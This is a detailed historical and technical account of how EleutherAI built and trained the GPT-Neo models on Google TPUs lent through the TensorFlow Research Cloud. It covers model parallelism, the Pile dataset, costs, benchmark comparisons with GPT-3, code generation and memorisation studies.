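# How EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on free Google TPUs

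## Free TPUs and the founding of EleutherAI, 2017 to July 2020

GPT-Neo is a family of open language models that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released in 2021. The models have between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They follow the published design of GPT-3, a far larger model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing its weights (the learned parameter values). EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on Google's own chips, which Google lent for free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC), a programme for researchers. The programme is now called the TPU Research Cloud (TRC).

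### TPUs, cores and slices

The chips are Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks and rents out through its cloud business. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. An ordinary processor fetches values from memory, calculates, and writes the result back, and accessing memory takes longer than the arithmetic. A TPU contains thousands of small circuits that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total, and pass the total to the next circuit, so the chip doesn't need to access memory during the multiplication. This design makes TPUs less flexible than ordinary processors. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, they cannot run a word processor or execute a bank transaction.

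Each third-generation (v3) TPU chip has two cores and 32 GiB of memory, or 16 GiB per core. Google mounts four chips on each board, and in the early years "Cloud TPU" meant one board, so an announcement of 1,000 Cloud TPUs meant 4,000 chips. A pod is many boards connected by a dedicated fast network. A slice is a part of a pod that one user runs as a single machine. The number in a slice's name is its number of cores, so a v3-256 has 256 cores on 128 chips.

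The speeds below are theoretical peaks in petaflops, or 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second. They are calculated from the per-chip figure in Google Cloud's *TPU v3* and, for the second generation, the per-core figure in *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019), a tutorial at the Hot Chips chip-design conference.

| Machine | Cores | Chips | Peak petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One v2 board ("Cloud TPU") | 8 | 4 | 0.18 |
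| v2-256 | 256 | 128 | 5.8 |
| v3-128 | 128 | 64 | 7.9 |
| v3-512 | 512 | 256 | 31.5 |
| Full v3 pod | 2,048 | 1,024 | 126 |

### GPT-3 and the wish for an open copy

A GPT-style model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

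OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It initially withheld the largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released successively larger versions over the following months, then the full weights late that year after seeing no significant misuse.

OpenAI did not repeat this with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's architecture almost unchanged but made the model more than a hundred times larger, at 175 billion parameters. They trained eight sizes, from 125 million parameters up, on 300 billion tokens each, and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew. The largest model could also learn a task from examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, with no change to its parameters. On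 TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% with examples, compared with a previous record of 68%.

Much of the information needed to copy GPT-3 was public. Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate for all eight of their models, including ones with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the two largest sizes that GPT-Neo would later reach. They did not publish the weights or the training text, and few outsiders could match the cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) that Microsoft had provided for training.

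OpenAI instead offered access through an API, a service that receives text from a customer and sends text back. In its announcement of 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models: sales would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most people to run, and the company could cut off users who did harm, which it could not do once it had released the weights. People disagree about the last reason because the control that lets a company stop a spammer also lets it decide which researchers may study the model, and how closely.

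EleutherAI's members sided with the researchers. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues' *EleutherAI* (2022), early participants wanted a comparably capable model that the public could use and scrutinize, so that its dangers "would not be hidden behind closed doors". Connor Leahy, one of the founders, argued in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* that convincing machine-made text would get cheaper whether or not the group released anything, and that the real effect of a release would be to give academics access. Both statements came after the project was under way. At the start, the members' motives were much less serious, and they already had the means to do the work.

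### The TensorFlow Research Cloud

Google had announced TFRC three years earlier, on 17 May 2017. In *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, product manager Zak Stone (2017) promised free access to a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs for research "that might not be possible otherwise". He stressed that applicants did not have to be academics and particularly encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds". Google would choose among the proposals on a rolling basis and grant each successful applicant a limited amount of compute time. People could apply again with new projects.

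In return, researchers had to share their results openly, such as in a peer-reviewed paper, code or a blog post. They also had to give Google detailed feedback on the programme and the TPUs, and to "imagine a future in which ML acceleration is abundant".

By October 2019 the terms were more concrete. In a conference talk, *Great TensorFlow Research Cloud projects from around the world*, Stone (2019) offered the audience a starting grant of five regular and 20 preemptible Cloud TPUs for several months. Google could take back the preemptible TPUs at any moment. Anyone who outgrew the grant could ask the team for more, possibly including time on a pod. Stone warned that Google's other cloud services still cost money, though TPUs made up most of the bill for this kind of work.

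Some grants were large; one Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on training smaller networks used at least 40,000 hours of Cloud TPU time. Others went to spare-time work. Jade Abbott, a software developer from South Africa, had been paying for GPUs herself to build translation models for southern African languages before TFRC lent her TPUs. The grateful accounts that survive come from people Google admitted. More than 26,000 people had contacted the programme, and Stone reported that it had admitted some 1,250 researchers, about one in twenty.

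Google said it would gain feedback and healthier open research. Stone hoped that free hardware would lead to published work, which would help more people reach the frontier and continue the cycle. Google probably also benefited commercially, though this is an inference. The 2017 post advertised a parallel programme for businesses that wanted TPUs for proprietary work. Cloud TPUs were new, and companies considering renting them would want working code and engineers who knew the hardware. TFRC produced both, since its users had to learn to use the chips and then publish what they did. Lending preemptible machines may also have cost Google little if they would otherwise have stood idle, but Google gave no figures.

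### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In the spring of 2019, Leahy used a TFRC grant to try to reproduce the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. His project was the clearest example of how much a TFRC grant could make possible. He was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, self-taught in machine learning and without funding. Leahy writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had never used a TPU or a model of this type before.

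Google first gave Leahy a handful of single v2 TPUs. He planned to link them, using a feature described in the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. After losing hours to crashes, he read the source code and discovered that nobody had written the feature, so he needed a pod slice. Whenever he ran short of compute he mentioned it to the TFRC team, and "they usually just gave me what I asked for". He got a full v2-256 this way and, on another occasion, a preemptible v3-512. The v3-512 had the chips of 64 Cloud TPU boards, and Leahy believed it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He trained on it for about a week, with interruptions. The project took around 200 hours of his time and 600 to 800 euros in other cloud costs for building the dataset, testing the code and running the experiments. He also reported the TPU faults he found to Google, which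 had asked for feedback.

Memory was a tighter limit than speed. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and an algorithm called an optimiser sets the size of the change. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At 32 bits per number, 1.5 billion parameters take up about 6 GB. The gradients need another 6 GB and Adam's averages 12 GB, which makes 24 GB, more than the 16 GiB of a v3 core. At 16 bits the total drops to 12 GB, but the intermediate results of training also need space, and Leahy still could not make the model fit.

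The simplest way to use 512 cores is data parallelism, in which every core holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. Adding cores this way speeds up training but does not make room for a larger model. Leahy saved memory by using Adafactor, an optimiser that stores only row and column summaries of the squared gradients. For a grid of 1,600 by 6,400 parameters, that means storing 8,000 numbers instead of the roughly 10 million that Adam keeps. Even with Adafactor, a model much larger than GPT-2 would not fit on one core and would have to be split between several, which EleutherAI later used Google's Mesh TensorFlow library to do.

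The copy turned out much weaker than the original. Language-model tests often use perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model's prediction amounts to, so lower is better. With help from OpenAI, Leahy, in *Addendum* (2019), obtained these scores:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

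Leahy doubted that his model generated text as well as OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. He had the hardware and the published architecture, but he had to collect his own training text and guess at the training code and settings that OpenAI had not disclosed. He thought he had found what was holding the model back and that it would be easy to fix, but he did not say what it was.

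He never released it. On 6 June 2019 he had announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind a week later, partly because even a poor model might reduce the compute someone else needed to develop a good one. He also felt that a release would undercut the argument for caution that he had come to accept. That August, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that several organisations had built the systems to train a full-size model, but nobody had publicly released one.

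### A more ordinary grant

In the spring of 2020, a 17-year-old about to start a software engineering degree wanted to train ALGPT-2, a leaner variant of GPT-2. The student had a smaller TFRC allocation of five single v3 TPUs and emailed to ask for a pod. The next day, TFRC offered a preemptible v3 slice with 128 cores for seven days.

That was a quarter of the cores Leahy had, and a week was too short to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student instead trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, according to an account that Weights & Biases republished as *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*. A run of 100,000 training steps took about 20 hours. OpenAI's full 800,000 steps would have taken about 160 of the week's 168 hours, leaving too little time for ALGPT-2, the variant that was the point of the project. So the student stopped at roughly an eighth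 of the original training and reached a perplexity of about 21, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model. ALGPT-2, which saved memory by reusing one set of parameters in every layer, reached 31.

Google took the slice back every 24 hours, so most runs had to resume from a saved copy at least once. The free pod also generated hundreds of gigabytes of logs, for which Google's cloud charged around $100, but introductory credits covered it. In one of the student's side experiments, runs with Adafactor ended about five points of perplexity worse than runs with a version of Adam. The optimiser may therefore have contributed to the weakness of Leahy's copy, but a five-point difference on a small model is far too small to explain a gap of a hundred or more.

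### July 2020

At the end of June 2020, Google researchers published a paper on GShard, a system that lets programmers use short annotations to specify how to split a model across many chips and leaves the rest to the compiler. They had used it to train a translation model of more than 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 TPU v3 accelerators. That parameter count is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion, because GShard's model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. TFRC lent out the same type of chip, though Leahy had never had more than a quarter as many.

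On 3 July, Leahy posted a link to the paper on the Discord server of TPU Podcast, a machine-learning community. According to EleutherAI's *FAQ*, he proposed to "give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days", and Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically." Leahy later told VentureBeat the suggestion was "something of a joke". After a few days of making plans there, the group set up its own server, called LibreAI. By the end of July they had renamed it EleutherAI, from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI counts Leahy, Gao and Sid Black as its founders. Phang and colleagues recall that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and that few came from academic machine learning.

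Unlike other people who wanted an open GPT-3, they had access to TPUs, because Leahy still had his TFRC access from the GPT-2 project. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) called this "a generous amount of TPUs" and said that the members, stuck at home in the pandemic, had not expected to get very far with it. But Google could renew or withdraw the quota, and in October 2020 EleutherAI described what it had as "limited access to preemptible TPUs". It planned to ask for more ("please, sir, may I have some more?") so that it could train the big models.

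## Building and training GPT-Neo, July 2020 to early 2021

The free TPUs limited the group's choice of software. Programmers controlled Cloud TPUs through TensorFlow (Google Cloud, 2018). EleutherAI said that JAX, a newer Google library that later made the chips easier to use, was still too immature. The TPUs also could not read files from a user's own disk, so the group had to keep the training text in Google's cloud storage.

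EleutherAI was aiming for a model the size of GPT-3, which was too large to fit on one core. It therefore used TensorFlow with a second Google library, Mesh TensorFlow, which splits a model's arrays of numbers across many cores. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer et al., 2018) describes how the library's creators used it to train models with 5 billion parameters on up to 512 cores, setting records in English-to-French translation and on a language-modelling test. Those models were nearly twice the size of the largest GPT-Neo model, but a thirty-fifth of the size of GPT-3.

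### Splitting a model across 256 cores

The programmer must give Mesh TensorFlow two instructions. The mesh shape arranges the cores in a grid and names each dimension of the grid. The layout specifies which dimensions of the model's arrays to split, and along which dimension of the grid. If the layout leaves out a dimension, that dimension stays whole on every core. All the cores run the same program at the same time, each on its own pieces of the arrays. *FlowPM* (2020), a paper on cosmological simulations that use the library, describes the mesh shape and the layout.

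For example, EleutherAI's sample settings for GPT3_XL, its name for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, set the mesh shape to `x:128,y:2`, a grid of 128 pairs of cores (256 in total). The layout is `batch:x,memory_length:y,embd:y`. Both values are from the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code.

The first part of the layout, `batch:x`, divides each batch of text among the 128 pairs of cores, which is called data parallelism. A batch has 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each pair gets four sequences. The last part, `embd:y`, splits the model between the two cores of a pair, which is called model parallelism. The model represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers (its width), and each core holds 1,024 of them, along with the matching half of each large grid of parameters. The middle part, `memory_length:y`, splits the list of earlier tokens that the model looks back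 at between the same two cores.

Suppose a pair of cores has to multiply a token's 2,048 numbers by a grid of 2,048 by 8,192 parameters. Each core stores half the grid, about 8.4 million parameters, and multiplies it by its own 1,024 numbers. This gives each core 8,192 partial totals, which the cores send each other and add to get the final result. They do this repeatedly in every layer. The 128 pairs combine their gradients only at the end of the step, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

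Splitting the model across cores lets it fit in memory. As with Leahy's GPT-2, training with Adam in 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 21 GB for 1.3 billion parameters. A v3 core has only 16 GiB (about 17 GB). Split between two cores, the model takes up about 10.4 GB on each, which leaves almost 7 GB for the intermediate results of training. A model with 2.7 billion parameters would need 43 GB, which is too much for two cores but would fit on four.

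These sums are illustrative and do not record the memory EleutherAI used. The sample settings select bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, which would lower the total if the program used it for stored values as well as for calculations. The settings also save memory by having each pair process its four 2,048-token sequences one at a time, and by having the program discard many intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, which takes extra computing time.

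Changing the two instructions is enough to switch between kinds of parallelism. Hugging Face's *gpt2 small*, a copy of EleutherAI's settings for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, uses only data parallelism. EleutherAI's *GPTNeo example notebook*, which let people run the finished models on eight free TPU cores, uses only model parallelism.

| Settings | Mesh shape | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
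| Smallest GPT-2 | `all:64` | 64 copies of the model, one per core, with 8 sequences each |
| GPT3_XL sample | `x:128,y:2` | 128 copies, each on 2 cores, with 4 sequences each |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B in the notebook | `x:4,y:2` | One copy across all 8 cores |

The notebook splits a grid of 26.2 million parameters into eight pieces of about 3.3 million each. Even so, EleutherAI warned that the 2.7-billion-parameter model probably would not fit in the free TPUs' memory for further training, though generating text with it worked fine.

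### Working with Mesh TensorFlow

Programmers had to make the hardest decisions themselves when using the library, and *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) lists several of the difficulties. Users had to work out a layout by hand and make sure each core got a piece of a reasonable size. They could not split two dimensions of one array along the same dimension of the grid. The GPT3_XL layout, for example, assigns both the width and the list of earlier tokens to `y`, which works only if no array contains both. Communication between cores also slowed training, so it made sense to split a model over as few cores as its memory needs allowed.

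The same paper notes that Mesh TensorFlow did not work with newer versions of TensorFlow, and that its developers had tested some features only on accelerators, particularly TPUs. Mesh TensorFlow sometimes detected a machine's GPUs but still ran most of the calculations on the CPU. The software record for EleutherAI's own code, *GPT-Neo* (2021), describes the code as designed for TPUs and advises against using GPUs, although it "should also work" on them. The free TPUs had therefore led the group to write code that it could not easily run on other hardware.

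EleutherAI wrote in a light-hearted anniversary post that its code had "so many problems" that fixing them took priority over releasing the models. It blamed TensorFlow's documentation above all. Sid Black, who led the model training, welcomed a newcomer to "the tensorflow mesh wastelands". In another message he complained that two functions for renaming a dimension had almost the same name but did different things. Leahy joked about debugging at two in the morning. One crash, which happened in only one Python installation, stopped when Gao moved a line that loaded another library to the top of the program. The post's stories don't show how much time the group lost.

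### October 2020

By 27 October 2020, less than four months after Leahy's joke, EleutherAI had trained many models. The largest it had fully trained had 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the GPT-2 that Leahy had tried to copy. It was trained on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the collection OpenAI had used for GPT-2. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo that the group later released was a separate model, trained on different text. EleutherAI thought its models were doing well, though it gave no scores. It let anyone on its Discord server try the early ones, "mostly to laugh at how terrible they were".

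The largest model EleutherAI had begun to train had 100 billion parameters, but the group had not finished training it. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs 1.6 TB of memory. A v3-256 TPU slice has about 4.4 TB, so the model could fit if the layout spread it over enough cores. Training it on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, would still take more than a year on that slice, even if the cores ran at 30% of their peak speed without a break. The partial run showed that the code could split a model of this size across cores, but gave little indication of whether the group could finish training one.

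People often suggested that EleutherAI also get computing power from the graphics cards in volunteers' own machines. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, already worked this way, and a library called hivemind was meant to do the same for neural networks. EleutherAI considered and rejected the idea.

One reason was that the computers would have to communicate too much. Folding@home's volunteers can work on separate pieces independently, but in ordinary training every copy of the model needs the combined gradients before the next step. For 1.3 billion parameters, the gradients take up 2.6 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them once over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 17 minutes, while a v3-256 could plausibly complete a whole step in two seconds. Compressing the gradients would narrow the gap, but closing it would require extreme compression. Mixture-of-experts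 models such as GShard's are easier to spread across computers, but EleutherAI said that they performed significantly worse than regular models.

The group also doubted that it could recruit enough volunteers to exceed the computing power it already had, even before counting the losses from spreading the work out. A malicious volunteer could send in false results, and existing methods either did not protect against this or would have slowed training enormously. EleutherAI called volunteer training at this scale an unsolved problem and invited experts to get in touch, but with free TPUs, it had little reason to solve the problem first.

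### The Pile

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI had to assemble its own. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but the members found the quality of its ordinary text appalling. Under Gao's leadership, they built the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of text from 22 sources. It includes academic papers, legal documents, online fiction, video subtitles, comments from the technology forum Hacker News, and descriptions of medical research grants.

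One component, OpenWebText2, consists of web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The score served as a proxy for quality because there were too many pages to judge by hand. EleutherAI decided not to include Discord conversations, partly because the participants might not expect or want their messages to appear in a public dataset.

EleutherAI (2021) reported that models trained on the Pile did moderately better on standard language-modelling tests and much better on a test made from the Pile. A model usually predicts text better when it has trained on similar text, which makes the second result less impressive. The group published its paper on the Pile on 1 January 2021, along with the code to rebuild the collection.

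### The two large GPT-Neo models

After finishing the Pile, EleutherAI used its TPUs to train models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which it regarded as proofs of concept for much larger ones. By 18 January, its project page listed the next task as adapting its separate GPU code to models of more than 200 billion parameters.

GPT-Neo differs from a plain GPT-2 mainly in its attention layers, which use earlier tokens to interpret the current one. In a global layer, each token can draw on up to 2,048 earlier tokens. In a local layer, it can draw on only the most recent 256, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo*. The two kinds alternate, so information from far back can still reach every token through the global layers. GPT-3 alternates its layers in a similar way.

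Local attention reduces computation, since over a full sequence a global layer compares about 2.1 million pairs of tokens and a local layer about 0.5 million. The effect on total training time is modest, though, because most of the arithmetic in a model of this size is multiplication by the parameters. In a global layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that multiplication takes about 100 million operations per token, while comparing and combining tokens takes about 8 million. EleutherAI also said it had found a mix of global and local attention "important for robust performance", but it did not publish the comparison behind this claim.

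The released models do not match the GPT3_XL sample, although the name and parameter count suggest that one should. The table combines the settings from the sample and EleutherAI's notebook with the step counts from EleutherAI's model descriptions, *GPT-Neo 1.3B* and *GPT-Neo 2.7B*. An attention head is a part of an attention layer that compares tokens in its own way.

| | GPT3_XL sample | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
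|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| Attention | All global | Alternating | Alternating |
| Training steps | 286,150 | 362,000 | 400,000 |

The sample is therefore a reliable guide to how EleutherAI split models across cores, but not to the exact design of the models it released.

### Tokens, computing time and price

A batch of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains 1,048,576 tokens, so the sample's 286,150 steps come to 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3. At the same batch size, the released models' 362,000 and 400,000 steps come to about 380 billion and 420 billion tokens, the totals EleutherAI reported. The notebook gives a batch of only 256 sequences for the smaller model, which would halve its total. EleutherAI probably reduced the batch so that the notebook would run on eight cores.

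The whole Pile is about 220 billion tokens, assuming roughly four bytes of text per token, so both training runs probably used much of it more than once.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition needed to make a prediction, and the other four are used to calculate the gradients. This gives about 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 6.8 × 10²¹ for the larger one.

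EleutherAI does not appear to have documented which slice it used for either model. Several hints suggest that it was a v3-256. The GPT3_XL sample is for 256 cores, and in the copy on Hugging Face, the settings files for models from the smallest up to 13 billion parameters have names ending in "256". In EleutherAI's *Position encoding shootout*, a log of later experiments, a member described trying to replicate a Mesh TensorFlow run of a 1.3-billion-parameter model "for use on a V3-256". EleutherAI could still have used a different slice, or several slices during a run.

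A v3-256 has a theoretical peak of 15.7 petaflops, but training never reaches it because cores spend time waiting for data and for each other. EleutherAI did not publish what share of the peak it reached, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Share of peak speed | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 days, $67,000 | 25 days, $154,000 |
| 30% | 7 days, $45,000 | 17 days, $102,000 |
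| 40% | 5 days, $33,000 | 13 days, $77,000 |

The prices assume $1 per core per hour. That matches the $32 an hour for a 32-core v3 slice in Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* and the $8 an hour for an eight-core board on Google Cloud's July 2020 price list. At 30% of peak speed, renting the slice to train both models would have cost about $147,000. This excludes earlier models, failed runs, experiments and any time lost when Google took back preemptible machines.

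Preemptible boards cost 70% less, at $2.40 an hour, but customers could not combine single boards to work on one model. That required a pod slice, which, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, was available only to customers who had an evaluation quota or committed to at least a year. A year of a 256-core slice of the older v2 chips cost about $1.06 million. A volunteer group with $147,000 to spend might therefore have been unable to rent a slice for the few weeks it needed. TFRC had lent Leahy slices of this kind for free since 2019.

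## The March 2021 release and how close it came to GPT-3

EleutherAI left the finished models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, in storage for months and, by its own account, "promptly forgot about them". Sid Black announced the release of the weights on 21 March 2021 and said the group would now mostly archive the code.

EleutherAI put the model files on The Eye, an online archive, where anyone could download them without applying for access. Its notebook also included instructions for fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on other text. On 30 March, Hugging Face added GPT-Neo to its Transformers software library, so people could run it with a few lines of Python.

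EleutherAI then released two smaller models. It uploaded the 125-million-parameter weights on 6 April, according to the file history in its *gpt-neo-125m* (2021). The date of the 350-million-parameter model is less certain, but aitextgen (2021), a text-generation tool, offered it by 18 April. EleutherAI later withdrew that model and now lists only the other three.

Sources give different licences for GPT-Neo, apparently because the licence changed. Model Attribution Challenge's *gpt-neo-125M*, a copy of the smallest model's files as they stood at the end of 2021, has the Apache 2.0 licence. EleutherAI's page now lists the MIT licence, probably since a December 2022 edit labelled "Correct metadata". Both licences allow commercial use and modification.

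The group had not expected many people to care about such small models, but by July 2021 it was celebrating more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face. The smallest model was still getting about 157,000 downloads a month in early 2025, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 125M*, although such counts include automated downloads.

### A record with an exception

According to Phang and colleagues, GPT-Neo 2.7B was the largest openly available English model of GPT-3's type, known as decoder-only, with one exception. The weights of Megatron-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, were already public, but Phang and colleagues exclude that model because it performed much worse than far smaller ones. Several attempts to run Megatron-11B also failed to reproduce its reported quality, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, a copy of the description of EleutherAI's next model.

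An 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, which learns by filling gaps in a text, was also public. Stella Biderman, a leading member of EleutherAI, therefore exaggerated when she said in a statement for the US Senate that three successive EleutherAI models, apparently including GPT-Neo, had each been "the largest open source language model in the world".

### Scores on language tests

EleutherAI's README, the introductory page for its code, compared GPT-Neo 2.7B with the GPT-3 model of the same size on four tests:

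- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which people can usually guess only if they have read the whole passage.
- Winogrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Guessing scores 50%.
- PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as a household repair. Guessing again scores 50%.
- HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. Guessing scores 25%.

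The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with scores from the README and the later GPT-J description. The GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's own.

| Test | GPT-Neo 2.7B (README) | GPT-Neo 2.7B (later) | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 76.2 |
| Winogrande | 56.5 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 62.3 | 70.2 |
| PIQA | 72.1 | 73.0 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
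| HellaSwag | 42.7 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 78.9 |

In the README, GPT-Neo trails the GPT-3 model of its size by three to six points on three of the tests, but by 20 points on HellaSwag. Most of that gap seems to come from the scoring, because GPT-2's HellaSwag score also rose between the two tables, from 40.0% to 50.9%, although its weights had not changed since 2019.

The likely cause is the length of the endings. A model's probability for an ending is the product of its probabilities for each token, so long endings tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. Suppose the right ending has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, and a wrong ending has 10 tokens, each with a probability of one third. The wrong ending is then about 18 times as probable, even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for this, and Brown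 and colleagues did so for most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tests. If EleutherAI did not do so in the README but did in the later table, that would explain why HellaSwag changed so much while LAMBADA, where the answer is a single word, did not change.

With the later scores, the HellaSwag gap shrinks to seven points. GPT-Neo 2.7B then looks roughly equal to GPT-3 1.3B, a model half its size, doing slightly worse on three tests and slightly better on HellaSwag. That is disappointing for a model that took about 40% more training compute than GPT-3 2.7B. GPT-Neo was still mostly a clear improvement on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, scoring 11 points higher on LAMBADA and five higher on HellaSwag, but three lower on Winogrande. The full GPT-3 was between eight and 23 points ahead of GPT-Neo.

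Differences of a point or two mean little here. OpenAI and EleutherAI did not word the questions identically. Some test questions may also have been in the training text, since EleutherAI had not removed test material from the Pile and OpenAI had failed to remove some of it from GPT-3's training text.

EleutherAI also tested models on the Pile, measuring bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the unit allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into different tokens. GPT-Neo still had an advantage because it had trained on text from the same sources. It had learned how court opinions in the Pile cite cases and how research papers there set out formulas. Some passages also occur many times in the Pile, so copies may have ended up in both the training and test portions.

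### Writing code

About 8% of the Pile is code from GitHub, where programmers share their work, and this also gave GPT-Neo an advantage in programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model, Codex, and compared it with GPT-Neo. They wrote 164 short Python problems by hand, because published ones might already be in the models' training data. Each problem in the set, called HumanEval, has a description of a function and several automatic tests that a correct function must pass.

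GPT-Neo 2.7B solved 6.4% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 21.3% at least once. OpenAI's ordinary GPT models of similar size solved almost none either way. Codex, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT models on code, did far better for its size. A version with only 85 million parameters roughly matched GPT-Neo, and the 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reported 88.4% for GPT-4 and 7.9% for GPT-Neo.

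Outsiders could also retrain GPT-Neo because its weights were public. For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from programming websites, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition questions. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 2.7B on half of the problems and tested it on the rest. They tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, giving it a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

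| Model | Introductory test cases passed | Introductory problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, fine-tuned | 7.40% | 1.30% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, fine-tuned | 14.68% | 3.90% |
| GPT-3 175B, examples only | 0.57% | 0.20% |

GPT-Neo's lead over GPT-3, a model 65 times its size, reflects fine-tuning more than it reflects the difference between the two models. The comparison with GPT-2 is fairer, since GPT-2 had received extra training on 30 GB of Python code. But Hendrycks and colleagues had removed likely solutions to the problems from that code, and nobody had done the same for the Pile.

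GPT-Neo's absolute results were poor. It solved none of the competition problems, and some of its successes on other problems were luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 18 solved problems that had only two or three test cases and found that nine of the programs were wrong. Some problems have only "YES" or "NO" answers, so a wrong program can easily pass two tests.

### Memorised training text

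GPT-Neo was most useful for studying memorisation, a model's tendency to reproduce passages from its training text word for word. Memorisation can expose personal information and make a model seem better at writing than it is.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens of each exactly. They always chose the model's most probable next token, so the result did not depend on chance. They selected many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile, because a random sample would contain too few to show the effect of repetition.

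GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 40% of these passages. A similarly sized GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases that any good model could predict. The comparison suggests that GPT-Neo had memorised most of the passages it completed. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also led to more completions. GPT-J, EleutherAI's later model with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450.

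These percentages are high because of how the passages were selected. In a random sample, GPT-J completed about 7% of long passages. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was recoverable from GPT-J, after allowing for what GPT-2 could complete without having seen the Pile. An earlier study of GPT-2 had identified 600 memorised passages, a tiny fraction of that model's 40 GB of training text.

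For this experiment, researchers need the training text so they can draw prompts from it, check the continuations and count how often each passage occurs. They also need a model in several sizes that they can run about a million times without paying for each request or worrying that the provider might change or filter the output. GPT-3's customers did not have its weights or training text.

Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on OPT, a family of models that Meta had trained on a collection overlapping with the Pile. Even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Meta might have prevented memorisation by removing duplicates, or its models might have memorised other text that the test did not cover. The researchers could not tell which without Meta's training collection.

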